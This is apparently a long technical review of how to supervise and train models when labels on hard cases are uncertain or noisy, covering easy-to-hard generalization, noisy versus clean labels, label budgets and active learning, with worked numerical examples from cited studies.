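Checking one source against another looks somewhat more promising. People's errors correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). But assistance raised the correlation between people's errors and the models', so a developer who wants an independent check should collect some judgments from people working without it.

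### Partial deletion and undetected doubt

A critic can object that reducing the weight of uncertain labels is just a milder form of deletion, with some of the drawbacks of both keeping and discarding them. Suppose a developer gives the invented judge's 300 uncertain labels a quarter of the normal weight. Recognizably hard work then supplies about 10% of the total training weight, compared with 30% at full weight and none after filtering. Answers with a hidden flaw account for 57% of the weight on wrong labels, compared with 35% at full weight and 73% after filtering. The objection applies less to soft labels, which can correct an overconfident reward model, and to rerouting, which can supply a better label.

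All of these methods also need a measure of doubt that tracks actual mistakes, whether it comes from stated confidence, disagreement or inconsistent answers. How well stated confidence tracks mistakes is a separate empirical question. The hypothetical judge made 80 confident errors on answers with a hidden flaw, and any method that relied on that judge's doubt would leave those errors at full weight.

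## Does training on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

Discarding the hypothetical judge's 300 uncertain labels does little harm if a student trained on the 600 routine answers also handles the recognizably hard ones well. Otherwise, discarding them removes the only direct supervision on the hard answers, where it matters most.

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a student trained only on easy cases performs on hard ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) treats relying on this generalization as one of two ways to train AI agents for research that people can't reliably judge, the other being scalable oversight. If researchers could predict how a student generalizes, nobody would have to evaluate the hard work itself. The approach looked very promising in 2024, but the evidence has become more mixed since.

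### Ten easy examples in a prompt

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions under three conditions. A model had no examples to learn from, examples made from easy questions, or examples made from hard ones, always with correct answers. Their measure, supervision gap recovered (SGR), is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy examples provide:

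SGR = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

Suppose a model answers 50% of college physics questions correctly with no examples, 58% after seeing high school questions and 60% after seeing college questions. The high school questions raised accuracy by 8 points and the college questions by 10, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated recovery for trust functions the same way, but with a weak model's labels in place of clean labels on easy questions.

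In the main experiments, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt. Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the thinking skill required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how poorly smaller models predicted the right answer. The main results ranged from about 70% to 100%:

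| Dataset | Hard questions | SGR | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 8th grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Rated hardest by experts | 98% | ±36 |
| ARC | Most demanding thinking skills | 100% | ±20 |
| MMLU (science and math) | College level | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Four or five facts to combine | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Six to 11 reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

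Only the ARC results are at all precise. The StrategyQA estimate is compatible with anything from no recovery to full recovery. Models of other sizes and families gave broadly similar results, which makes the overall pattern more believable than most of the individual estimates.

Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. The math results fit that explanation well. With eight examples drawn from all difficulty levels, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 4.8% to 56.2%, and so few examples can't have taught it arithmetic. They also tried trivially simple examples that showed only the format of the task. Scores still depended on how hard the examples were, so the model was getting more from them than the format.

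Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science and math questions, SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. Even 57% is impressive for training on 3rd-grade examples, but experts could still answer the college questions. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to problems such as open scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining.

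### Learning to judge instead of to solve

A model can also learn to evaluate solutions on easy cases and then evaluate solutions to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this on MATH competition problems, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models on solutions to easy problems, mostly with each step labeled for correctness, and then used the models to score solutions to hard problems.

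An evaluator may plausibly transfer better than a solver because checking a step can be easier than finding it. A level 5 problem may need a substitution that the solver never finds, but checking the substitution once it is written down may take the same algebra as a level 2 problem. A hard solution often has more steps than an easy one, but many of them are familiar. The argument is weaker when a solution depends on a single step unlike anything in the easy problems.

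Sun and colleagues first used the reward models to score many solutions that a solver wrote for each problem, picking the answer with the highest total score. This beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver solved 52.5% of the problems on a test covering all five levels.

They then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter solver. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training on two sets of easy solutions, one written by GPT-4 and the other by ChatGPT.

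| Training | GPT-4 set, levels 1–3 | GPT-4 set, levels 4–5 | ChatGPT set, levels 1–3 | ChatGPT set, levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or on all problems, with the reward model scoring the hard ones | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The best solver scored 34.0% overall, against 33.0% for an earlier method trained on all five levels. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence for easy-to-hard generalization, but most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the test's roughly 260 hard problems, reinforcement learning produced about seven more correct answers than imitation alone with one set of solutions and about three more with the other. The team also decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 separate problems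 from all five levels, which required answers to some hard problems. Their results from choosing among solutions therefore support the claim better than their reinforcement learning results do.

The approach also worked on code, though the model solved few problems to begin with. A reward model trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. The chosen program passed every test on 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote one program. On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

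Later tests of step-by-step reward models had mixed results. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, found that existing reward models generalized poorly to harder problems. One with 7 billion parameters scored 70.8 on grade-school problems and 21.0 on the hardest set, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). But the same paper reports that a small evaluator trained only on MATH problems beat another open model of the same size on both Olympiad-level sets.

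### Chess puzzles rated above 2000

OpenAI researchers had already found signs of limited transfer in their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they trained student models on easy cases with true labels, so label errors could not explain any failure on hard ones.

The chess puzzles have ratings based on how often people solve them, on a scale like the one for players. The team trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff set between 800 and 1300. These models beat untrained ones on the test as a whole, and their advantage often extended past the cutoff to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated at least 2000, they did no better than untrained models and sometimes slightly worse.

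For the language tasks, the team defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it reliably. They kept the number of training questions fixed and gradually allowed harder ones. Accuracy generally rose, although large models trained only on easy questions often did well too. Small models improved at first, then got worse once the training questions were beyond their ability.

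Transfer looked much better when GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty and the team kept the easiest 30% or 50%. However, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra context made them easier for small models. If a ranking is that noisy, the easy subset contains many hard questions, so good transfer is not surprising.

### Ten levels of difficulty

The most detailed challenge to the results of 2024 appeared in November 2025. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six sets of questions. They used item response theory, a method that testing organizations use to grade exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the record of right and wrong answers:

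P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ − β]))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two answers. The resulting order of questions hardly changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the models.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. They trained seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They then tested each model on the other nine bins and subtracted the score it had before training.

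Students mostly improved on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training a 14-billion-parameter student on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the scale. When the training and test bins were far apart in difficulty, students sometimes did worse than before training. Training on hard problems also helped only to a limited extent on easy ones, and in one dataset, students trained on the hardest reasoning problems got worse at the easy ones.

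On GSM8K, Qwen students showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, but Llama students showed little. On ARC, training on any one difficulty level had almost no effect on performance on the others.

These results suggest training on a range of difficulties, and *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) supports that advice. It used a stronger model to guide student models as they trained on either very easy or very hard math problems. Both groups improved, but they generally remained behind students trained on a varied mixture.

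### Hard for people and hard for models

Some of the disagreement comes from how each team measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, and Kordi and colleagues relied on model performance. These measures can differ a great deal. The hardest tenth of ARC included a 3rd-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. The easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro included a college question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group between molecules.

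Kordi and colleagues compared the two kinds of difficulty using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were close to zero. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH.

The agreement between human and model difficulty seems to be better in competition mathematics than in most other subjects. Kordi and colleagues could not check MATH's difficulty levels because their version contained only level 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) used all five levels and found that difficulty for models generally rose with the human level, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34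 with human ratings on another set of math problems. By contrast, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found rather low correlations between models' and students' chances of answering correctly on school exams.

This matters for filtering because discarding the labels a human judge is unsure about removes cases that are hard for the judge. If the student finds different cases hard, the remaining labels will still cover much of the student's range of difficulty, and the developer would avoid the narrow training sets that did badly in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues. There is less reason to expect this in subjects where the judge and the student struggle with the same problems.

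Even difficulty for a single model can be hard to measure. Developers often estimate it by sampling a few answers and counting how many are right. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that a problem can move between categories when someone repeats the measurement on the same model. Performance on problems labeled unlearnable did improve with training, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

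### The gap, the baseline and the skill

The experiments also covered difficulty gaps of different sizes. Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 3 and tested on the next two levels, 4 and 5. Kordi and colleagues also found transfer between neighboring levels, but with wider gaps they found a steeper decline than the one Hase and colleagues saw between 8th-grade and 3rd-grade examples.

The choice of baseline can make the same result look like success or failure. Suppose a student scores 90% on hard questions before training and 91% after training on either easy or hard ones. Its SGR is 100%, because the easy questions were as useful as the hard ones. By the measure Kordi and colleagues used, training on easy questions added only one point, which looks like almost no transfer. This may partly explain why, on ARC, Hase and colleagues reported nearly full recovery while Kordi and colleagues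 reported gains close to zero. Kordi and colleagues also used models that had already learned to follow instructions, which may have had little untapped ability left for training to bring out.

SGR comes closer to measuring what the developer wants to know, which is how much the student loses without labels on hard cases. Kordi and colleagues didn't include a comparison with students trained and tested in the same bin, so their results don't show how much better students would have done with hard labels. But that comparison couldn't explain why some students got worse. The training itself may have done damage. An ARC bin has only 117 questions, and the students went through each bin five times. On MATH, training on the official solutions lowered every model's score so much that the researchers replaced those solutions with correct ones written by models.

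The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved performance on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning throughout, but Hase and colleagues got good transfer from a form of supervised fine-tuning, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

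The most basic disagreement is about whether training draws out a skill the model already has or has to teach it a new one. Easy examples are much less likely to help a model that can't already solve the hard problem. Two 2026 reinforcement learning studies on math problems illustrate the difference.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems. Leaving levels 4 and 5 out of the training set raised its accuracy on level 4 from 24.9% to 29.0%. Those problems were within the model's reach, since it solved about a quarter of them either way. *POPE* (2026) used problems for which the model struggled to find any correct solution to learn from. Adding easy problems to the training set sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model's performance then leveled off below that of a model trained on the hard problems alone.

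All these experiments involve problems that are hard to solve, whereas a filter removes problems that are hard to judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) comes closer to the developer's situation because it sorts training problems by how easily a program could check the answer. When a rule-based checker supplied the rewards, student models scored 39.6% after training on the easy-to-check problems and 35.7% after training on the hard-to-check ones, because rewards for the easy-to-check problems were more accurate. When a language model judged the answers, training on the hard-to-check problems gave the better score, 43.4% to 41.2%. So with a good enough judge, supervision on hard-to-check problems can be more useful than supervision on easy ones.

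### Building hard labels from easy answers

If easy training doesn't carry over by itself, a developer might use easy answers to construct labels for hard cases. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied a method in which the student labels its own training data:

1. The student answers the simpler parts of a hard problem.
2. A fixed rule or a model combines those answers into a label for the whole problem.
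3. The student trains on these labels, then repeats the process with harder problems.

For example, a student that can add two-digit numbers can compute 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77. Joining the sums gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The student started with numbers of up to seven digits and learned to add numbers of up to 23 digits. When it trained on its own direct answers to the longer problems, it improved little or not at all.

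Shin and colleagues show that the chance of such a label being wrong is at most ε + ξ, where ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong and ξ is the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when every part is right. For example, if a problem has five parts, the student gets each wrong 3% of the time, and the rule always works, then at most 15% of the labels will be wrong. If the student gets 40% of these problems wrong when it answers them directly, the composed labels are much more accurate.

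Small errors in the parts add up quickly, though. In a task that involved finding routes through connected rooms, students that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start eventually averaged 80.9% on routes through two to 13 rooms. Students that started at 79.9% reached 19.4%.

The rule fails when the second sum carries a digit into the first. For example, joining 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the right answer is 3405. Without a filter, these errors eventually undid the student's progress. A filter that removed every problem with a carry between blocks restored it. The student could then solve problems with such carries, even though the filter had removed them all from that round of labels. It had trained on carries inside blocks and may have learned to apply them between blocks.

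A similar filter did not work in another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The student labeled each long string by comparing the longest runs in the two shorter strings that formed it. That rule fails when a run crosses the join, so the researchers filtered out those cases. The remaining labels never included a run longer than those in the shorter strings. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either shorter string, the student's accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter.

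Losing coverage therefore did little harm when the remaining labels still exercised the missing skill, but a lot when they didn't. Results on short programs made from chains of commands fall between these two cases. Students knew every command individually, but some commands never appeared in their training chains. Average accuracy was 88% on chains of familiar combinations, 73% when one command had never appeared in a training chain, and 46% when none of the commands had.

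Composed labels can give reinforcement learning a starting point even when some are wrong. On a task that chained five string operations, a student trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward to learn from. After brief training on composed labels, only 77% of which were correct, the student improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

All of these tasks came with a known way to divide the problem and combine the answers. A long proof may divide into steps that a judge can check one at a time. It is much less clear how to divide the question of whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, or how to combine the answers to the smaller questions.

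## Is a noisy label on a hard case worth more than a clean one on an easy case?

Labels on hard cases usually cost more than labels on easy ones and contain more mistakes, so a developer with a limited budget may have to choose between good labels on easy cases and poor labels on hard ones. Three studies from 2024 compared options of this kind, and their results seem to conflict. In one, solutions to hard math problems were more useful than solutions to easier ones, even though 90% of the solutions to the hard problems ended in a wrong answer. In another, easy questions were more useful once the labels on hard questions had enough errors. In the third, the best choice depended on the budget.

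### Hard problems with wrong answers

In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) took hard math problems, such as those in school competitions and college entrance exams, and had GPT-4o-mini split each one into two or three subtasks that drew only on the original solution. This gave them 42,274 solutions to hard problems and 67,328 solutions to subtasks. They also had language models write a wrong solution to each problem, so they could set the share of wrong final answers anywhere from 0% to 100%. The student, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on easier math, then learned by imitating either the hard-problem solutions or the subtask solutions.

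Students trained on solutions to hard problems scored higher on all five tests of difficult math than those trained on subtask solutions. A student trained on hard solutions with 90% wrong final answers scored about 11 points higher on MATH than one trained on subtask solutions with 10% wrong. On a set of questions from China's college entrance exam, the gap was 16.9 points. The error rate had surprisingly little effect on the student's MATH score, which varied between the best and worst rates by 4.6 points with hard solutions and 9.4 points with subtask solutions.

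But a wrong final answer is a poor guide to how bad a solution is. He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of several models and counted the bad steps, those that were illogical or irrelevant. They did not count a step as bad if it followed correctly from an earlier wrong number. The share of bad steps varied greatly between models, and students scored lower when the share was higher. The table shows students trained on a mixture of hard solutions from one model and subtask solutions with 10% wrong answers.

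| Model that wrote the hard solutions | Wrong final answers | Bad steps in wrong solutions | Student's MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | About 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

On four of the five tests, students trained only on hard solutions from this version of Command-R did worse than students trained on subtask solutions. So a noisy hard solution is more useful than a clean easy one only if most of its reasoning is sound.

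Mixing the two kinds of solution may help a little. When half the hard solutions had wrong answers, adding subtask solutions raised the average score across the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%, a gain too small to mean much on tests of 118 to 500 questions. Two supposedly different conditions in this experiment also have identical scores on all five tests, probably because of a copying error, so the other mixtures are hard to interpret.

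### How much a wrong label can still teach

Wrong solutions to hard problems averaged 1.36 bad steps out of 13.08, and wrong solutions to subtasks averaged 1.14 out of 5.96. A rough estimate from these averages, which come from a small sample, is that the noisier hard training set, with 90% wrong answers, contained about 500,000 correct steps, more than the roughly 394,000 in the cleaner subtask set, with 10% wrong answers.

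A student that imitates a solution learns from all of it. Training minimizes

−Σ log P(next word | problem and earlier words)

with one term for every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). A slip near the end spoils a few terms and leaves the rest as useful as before.

A yes-or-no preference has only one term, so a wrong label reverses it. A reward model trained on mostly wrong preferences learns to favor the worse answer, as in the earlier example of a judge swayed by polish. Preferences with 90% wrong labels would be worse than useless, whereas the student learned a good deal from He and colleagues' solutions, which were 90% wrong. Their result doesn't show that the hypothetical judge's 300 uncertain grades are worth keeping, because those grades are single verdicts with no reasoning attached.

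Later experiments support this explanation. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a larger model's solutions, all of which had wrong final answers. A Gemma student with 2 billion parameters then scored 40% on grade-school math, compared with 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions and 29% after training on correct solutions written by people. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) likewise reports that 50 solutions with wrong answers brought out a model's reasoning about as well as 50 correct ones.

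The benefit disappeared when the reasoning was bad. Chandra and colleagues made a set of solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. After training only on these, the Gemma student scored 8% on MATH, compared with 12% before any training and 23% after training on solutions with correct answers. Correct answers also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. The same student scored 36% on Countdown after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

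The human-written solutions may have done poorly more because of their style than their correctness. When Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the human solutions to MATH problems, a 9-billion-parameter student model's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with either the correct or the wrong model-written solutions. Style probably explains less of He and colleagues' result, since language models wrote or reformatted the solutions in both of their sets.

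A more serious limitation for tasks too hard to judge is that the models that wrote He and colleagues' wrong solutions were almost certainly better at math than the student. When a person supervises a stronger model, the supervisor is the weaker one, and someone who can't follow a proof is unlikely to write 12 sound steps out of 13.

### When only the final answer counts

Reinforcement learning on math problems usually rewards only the final answer, so credit for sound steps can't offset a wrong label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with a measurable loss even when 20% to 30% were wrong.

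The damage also depends on which answers the student already tends to give. In a common version of this training, the student attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. If the label is a wrong answer that the student never gives, every attempt scores zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. If the student sometimes gives that wrong answer, training rewards it.

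Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both cases on 800 math problems. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 24.8% on six math tests.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Score when the student never gives the wrong answers | Score when the student sometimes gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
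| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

In the bottom row, the student had only 80 correct labels. These raised its score by more than 11 points when the other 720 labels were harmless, but when the other 720 rewarded its own mistakes, its score fell below where it was before training. The student evidently had much of the ability already, since training it toward its own most common answer, with no labels, gave 36.9%. Labels that were half wrong therefore gave no improvement over training without labels.

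Yang and colleagues did better by combining the two sources, replacing a label with the student's most common answer once that answer had stayed the same and become more frequent during training. With half the labels wrong, this raised the scores to 44.9% and 41.9%. A standard filter that keeps the examples with the smallest loss cut the score to 18.1% when the wrong labels matched the student's own mistakes. In this kind of training, a small loss often means that all the attempts got the same reward, so there was nothing to learn.

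For the same reason, correct labels on hard problems are very valuable here. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) limited training to a tenth of a set of grade-school math problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 34.2 points from the tenth it failed most often, but only 3.5 points from the tenth it solved most often, which it already got right on nearly every attempt. A Llama model that started out weaker could still learn from easy problems, and gained 36.5 points from them and 40.3 from hard ones.

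Clean, hard examples also help outside reinforcement learning. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), replacing easy translation examples with the same number of hard ones raised accuracy on specialized terms from 78.7% to 89.9%. A set in which a quarter of the examples were hard gave 71% of that gain. Both studies used hard cases with reliable answers, so they show how much a developer could lose by having no labels for hard cases, but they don't show that unreliable labels would prevent that loss.

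### When easy labels win

Hase and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues, using science and math questions from MMLU. They trained a linear probe on the internal activity of Llama 2 70B, using either high school or college questions, and tested it on college questions. They assumed that labels would be wrong twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Training on high school questions gave better results once 10% of the high school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong.

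A second test assumed that college labels cost twice as much as high school labels, so it compared 20 college labels with 40 high school labels. With training sets of 10 to 320 questions, training on the easy questions gave better results more often than not across the datasets.

The two-to-one ratios are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Hase and colleagues based the cost ratio on their data's 1,143 high school questions and 603 college questions. Those counts may show how many questions were easy to find, but they don't measure cost. For the error ratio, they pointed to estimates that experts score 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. These figures imply error rates of about 10% and at least 28%, but they come from two different tests, and MMLU isn't easy. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary of the work, Hase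 (2024) describes such ratios as common in practice.

The result also depends on how well easy training already worked. Suppose correct hard labels would raise the student's score by G points. Correct easy labels then raise it by SGR × G, where SGR is the supervision gap recovered. If errors destroy a fraction L of the hard labels' benefit, the hard labels are still the better choice as long as

(1 − L)G > SGR × G, or L < 1 − SGR

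In Hase and colleagues' main experiment with college questions, the SGR was 97%. If it were similar here, the hard labels would lose their advantage once errors removed 3% of their benefit. With 3rd-grade examples, where the SGR was 57%, errors could remove up to 43% of the benefit before the easy labels became more useful. Errors in the easy labels would raise these limits somewhat.

A wrong label on these questions is simply the wrong choice from a short list, so the student has nothing to salvage from it.

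### Labels at a tenth of the price

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked at price instead of difficulty. They used yes-or-no versions of language tasks and set the price of a good label at 1 unit and a weak one at 0.1. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the weak labels, and the student was Llama 3 8B. It trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones, using different questions from the same task. The best way to spend the money changed with the budget:

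| Budget, in good labels | Best purchase |
|---|---|
| Up to 64 | Only weak labels |
| 256 to 512 | Mostly weak labels, plus some good ones |
| 1,024 or more | Only good labels |

A budget of 64 buys either 64 good labels or 640 weak ones. The 64 good labels are too few to train the student well, but the 640 weak ones are right often enough to improve it. After enough weak labels, the student stops improving, and additional money is better spent on more accurate labels. With a large budget, the developer can buy all the good labels the student needs.

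The exact boundaries vary by task. On the three tasks for which Mallen and Belrose give detailed results, accuracy with the best purchase of labels rose from 70% at a budget of 65 to 77% at 257 and 87% at 4,097. At 257, about 90% of the labels in the best mixture were weak, or roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which split the budget almost evenly between the two types. At 1,025, about 30% of the labels in the best mixture were still weak. Using the student's uncertainty to choose which cases got good labels raised accuracy by about 2 points at a budget of 257.

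Stronger student models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's ability, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten labels. Even a small budget can buy enough good labels for a student like that.

In this experiment, anyone willing to pay can get a good label for any question. The weak labels are worse because they come from a cheaper model, not because the questions are harder. The three regimes therefore apply when expert time is the bottleneck. They don't help a developer decide what to do about research proposals that experts can't judge reliably at any price.

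Studies from 2026 that use real prices show that cheap labels aren't always noisy. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and less than $30 for 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. The larger set produced better classifiers in three of four cases. But GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as the human ones even with the same number of each, so the larger set mostly provided more labels of similar quality.

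Classifiers trained on the AI labels also made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. Their confidence was above 90% on 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A developer who used these classifiers as judges and filtered by confidence would miss more errors.

Where the AI labels were worse, using more of them did not fully make up for it. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), 1,497 human labels beat the same number of AI labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Using 7.6 times as many AI labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The AI labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so it would have been easy to buy more, but they might have repeated the same mistakes.

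### Buying labels and keeping them

The three 2024 results are compatible, partly because the studies used two kinds of labels. In the study by He and colleagues, the student learned from long solutions with a few bad steps. In the other two, by Hase and colleagues and by Mallen and Belrose, it learned from single choices, which are either right or wrong. Noisy supervision on hard cases looks much better when the judge supplies reasoning rather than only a verdict.

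The students also started with different amounts of knowledge. Llama 2 70B could already answer many college science questions, and a few examples at any level brought out that ability. The smaller student in the study by He and colleagues probably still had methods to learn, and a subtask shows only one piece of a long solution. A capable student may therefore need only a few clean labels for a skill it already has. For a skill it lacks, it needs to see solutions to hard problems, even if some of them are flawed.

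He and colleagues matched the two sets of labels by the problems they came from and did not price them, so a developer who could buy five sound subtask solutions for the price of one solution to a hard task might choose differently.

For a developer who already has uncertain labels, though, price is no reason to discard them. Mallen and Belrose's best plan at large budgets used no weak labels because the money did more good elsewhere, but they did not show that free weak labels would do harm. The invented judge has already graded the 300 recognizably hard answers, so those grades are worth keeping if adding them to the 700 confident ones improves the student. They may well improve it if their errors are random, but they could harm it if the errors follow a pattern.

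A developer who has not yet collected the labels can also ask the judge to explain each uncertain grade step by step. A judge who can't tell whether a proof holds may still be right about nine of its ten steps, and a student could learn from those nine. But if the judge is guessing on most of the steps, the explanation will be more like Command-R's solutions, and the developer would do better to collect labels on easier work.

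## What active learning shows about the cases a labeler is unsure of

In active learning, the student chooses which cases the judge will label. Researchers developed it to get more out of a small labeling budget. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, is to ask about the cases the student is least sure of. A student that is 99% sure an answer is correct will usually learn little from hearing that it is, but an undecided student will learn something from either label.

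There are two standard ways to measure the student's uncertainty. Least-confidence sampling picks the case whose most likely answer has the lowest probability. Entropy sampling picks the case with the highest entropy, the measure Guo and Yang used to filter the judge's labels. On yes-or-no questions, both pick the case where the student is closest to 50%.

A confidence filter seems to do the opposite of active learning, since it removes the cases the judge is unsure of. If the same cases are hard for both the student and the judge, a developer who used both methods would pay for labels and then delete them.

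### The student's doubt and the judge's doubt

The conflict eases once we distinguish the student's uncertainty from the judge's. The best cases to ask about are those where the student is unsure but the judge is sure.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner would like it to move. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second as equally likely. It asks whether the owner would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

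Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest value of

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true preferences)]

where H is entropy and E is an average over the preferences the owner might have. The left-hand term is the robot's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The right-hand term is how unsure the owner would be when answering. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the owner can give it easily.

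The same formula works for a yes-or-no grade. The table shows how many bits of information one label gives the student about the case if the judge's errors are random.

| | Judge is right 95% of the time | Judge is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Student is undecided | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Student is 95% sure, and well calibrated | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty sampling is based only on how unsure the student is, so it rates both cases in the top row as equally worth labeling. But a reliable label on a case the student is nearly sure of carries more information than an unreliable label on a case it is undecided about. These figures don't include what a label teaches the student about other cases, and including it could favor hard cases.

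The table also suggests that, of the invented judge's 300 uncertain grades, those the student is also unsure of are the most worth sending to an assisted judge. If assistance raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 80% on a case the student was undecided about, the information in the label would rise from 0.03 bits to 0.28.

Bıyık and colleagues compared their information-gain method with volume removal, a popular method that tries to rule out as many possible preferences as it can. They proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a choice between identical options, which is a useless question. In their user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior the system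 learned from those questions.

### What silence can reveal

A judge's doubt can be informative even when the judge gives no label. Suppose a robot carries a full cup, and the student must learn the speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the cup starts to spill. The judge correctly labels every speed below 0.4 as "safe" and every speed above 0.6 as "spills", but says "I don't know" in between.

Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 fits all these labels. If the true threshold is 0.4 and the student settles on 0.6, it will be off by 0.2 despite agreeing with every label. More labels below 0.4 or above 0.6 would not help. A student that picks the midpoint, 0.5, can be off by at most 0.1. If the range the judge leaves unlabeled is centered on the true threshold, the midpoint is exactly right.

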